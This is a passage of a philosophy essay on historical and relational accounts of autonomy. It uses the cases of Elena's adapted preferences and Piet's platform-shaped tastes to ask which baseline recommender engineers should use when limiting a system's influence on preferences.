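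Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, compares two accounts on which something might be wrong in Elena's case. Christman discounts a person's reflection if, for example, others have denied her all education, regularly punished her curiosity, or trained her to accept only one role. But in the version Baumann describes, he also requires that she would feel alienated from her inability to reflect if she considered its cause. Elena might not, because an upbringing that stops someone from asking questions can also leave her content not to ask them.

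Marina Oshana argues that a person's autonomy depends on her social position as well as her psychology. Among other things, she must have an adequate range of options, whether or not she minds lacking them. Elena fails this test however happy she is. Oshana's account avoids the regress because it doesn't require Elena's values to have come from earlier autonomous ones. But it concerns her control over her life more than whether a particular wish is her own. If a college opened in her town tomorrow, Elena would have more options, but her wish to keep house would be the same.

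A historical theorist can't simply add adaptation to the list of harmful processes. If a man with no ear for music stops wanting to be a violinist, he is probably better off. Elena's case may seem worse because other people unfairly withheld the alternatives from her. That explanation depends on a judgement about justice, which we can't get from a description of how her mind changed. Or it may seem worse because her upbringing left her unable to consider anything else. Haji and Cuypers would object to that even if the cause was poverty and nobody was to blame.

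### Piet changes platforms

Engineers face a similar problem when they choose a baseline. Suppose that in June Piet leaves his video platform for a new one. His liking for bees was 0.3 in January, on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier, and the old platform's clips have raised it to 0.7. The new platform's engineers want to limit how far their system moves his taste by October. A feed full of bee clips would keep his liking at 0.7, and a mixed feed would let it fade to 0.3. The table shows how much influence each feed would have when measured against five possible baselines, with made-up numbers.

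| Baseline | Piet's liking in October on the baseline | Distance from it with the bee feed | Distance from it with the mixed feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at his taste in June | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Default policy of random clips | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No intervention: he stays on the old platform | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No intervention: he gives up watching clips | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Frozen at his taste in January | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

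If the engineers allow a distance of at most 0.25, the first and third baselines permit only the bee feed, the fourth and fifth permit only the mixed feed, and the second permits both.

Each of these choices treats some part of the past as legitimate. If the engineers use Piet's taste in June as the baseline, the old platform's influence becomes the standard, and a feed that undoes it counts as tampering. A random default is not impartial either, even though nobody aims it at Piet, because it starts from his June taste and can show him only the clips the platform happens to hold.

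Even with "no intervention", Piet will spend his evenings somehow, and other influences will reach him. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US election, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. The baseline for those users would therefore depend on whether "no intervention" included Facebook.

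Going back to January removes the old platform's influence but keeps every earlier one. Perhaps Piet was indifferent to bees only because his schoolfriends used to laugh at boys who liked insects. An engineer looking for a taste free of suspect influences could keep going back until she reached a time when Piet was too young to have any tastes to measure.

So no baseline is neutral, but some suit a given purpose better than others. January is better if the aim is to avoid benefiting from the old platform's steering, and June is better if the aim is to respect the man who now gets up at six to look at the hives.

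Designers can also make this choice without noticing it. According to Kanwal and Tran, Carroll and colleagues' analysis implies that systems that infer goals from demonstrations favour people's early preferences. Systems trained on ratings favour the judgements people make after interacting with the system.

Kanwal and Tran do not settle which baseline their limit on influence should use. They suggest that minimal intervention may be right in some settings, while an educational program might need to be compared with a human tutor. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is appropriate for limiting manipulation but insufficient where existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. They think preserving a person's agency in such cases may require intervention.

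This seems right about Elena. If a job site limits its influence by comparing her with what she would have wanted without it, it has little room to interest her in engineering. But the concession gives a lot of power to whoever decides that Elena's wish encodes structural harm and another woman's religious faith does not. Kanwal and Tran say that someone has to choose which changes count as improvements, and that designers should make the choice explicit, but they offer no rule for making it. More modestly, the site could show Elena the full range of jobs, with honest information about each. Even that could count against the site on a frozen baseline if she changed her mind.

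### Whether it is enough to rule out certain processes

A negative historical condition requires only that certain processes be absent. It avoids the regress because, under it, the first premise is false. A person's first attitudes can be her own without coming from earlier autonomous ones, as long as none of those processes produced them.

Whether this works depends on how we describe those processes. Every infant acquires her first values without assessing them. If that counts as bypassing, nobody's first values pass, and the regress threatens to return. So a bypassing theorist should say that only existing capacities can be bypassed. Ordinary children then pass, but so does a child whose parents set out from birth to make her unable to doubt them, since she also had no capacities to bypass.

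The best fix is probably to add a condition, borrowed from Haji and Cuypers, that rules out early influences that prevent a child from developing those capacities. This condition is still negative, so it doesn't restart the regress. It may also cover Elena's case, if her upbringing left her unable to question it.

In a causal graph, the equivalent is to forbid certain paths, such as any effect of the new feed on Piet's taste that bypasses his deliberation. The engineers can apply this rule without assuming that his taste in June was formed in an acceptable way. To measure the effect of exposure, they still need a reference value, the number of bee clips he would otherwise have seen. But choosing that number requires them to assume less than they would if they had to specify how his preferences would otherwise have developed.

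The rule covers only what the new platform does. To judge the taste that Piet brought with him, the engineers would have to extend the graph back to the old platform, where they would find the four months of clips. They may find no records from the years before that, in which case the tastes he formed then would fail a positive condition for lack of evidence but pass a negative one.

The negative condition seems fairer, but it favours any influence that left no trace, and nobody recorded what Elena's town taught its girls to want.
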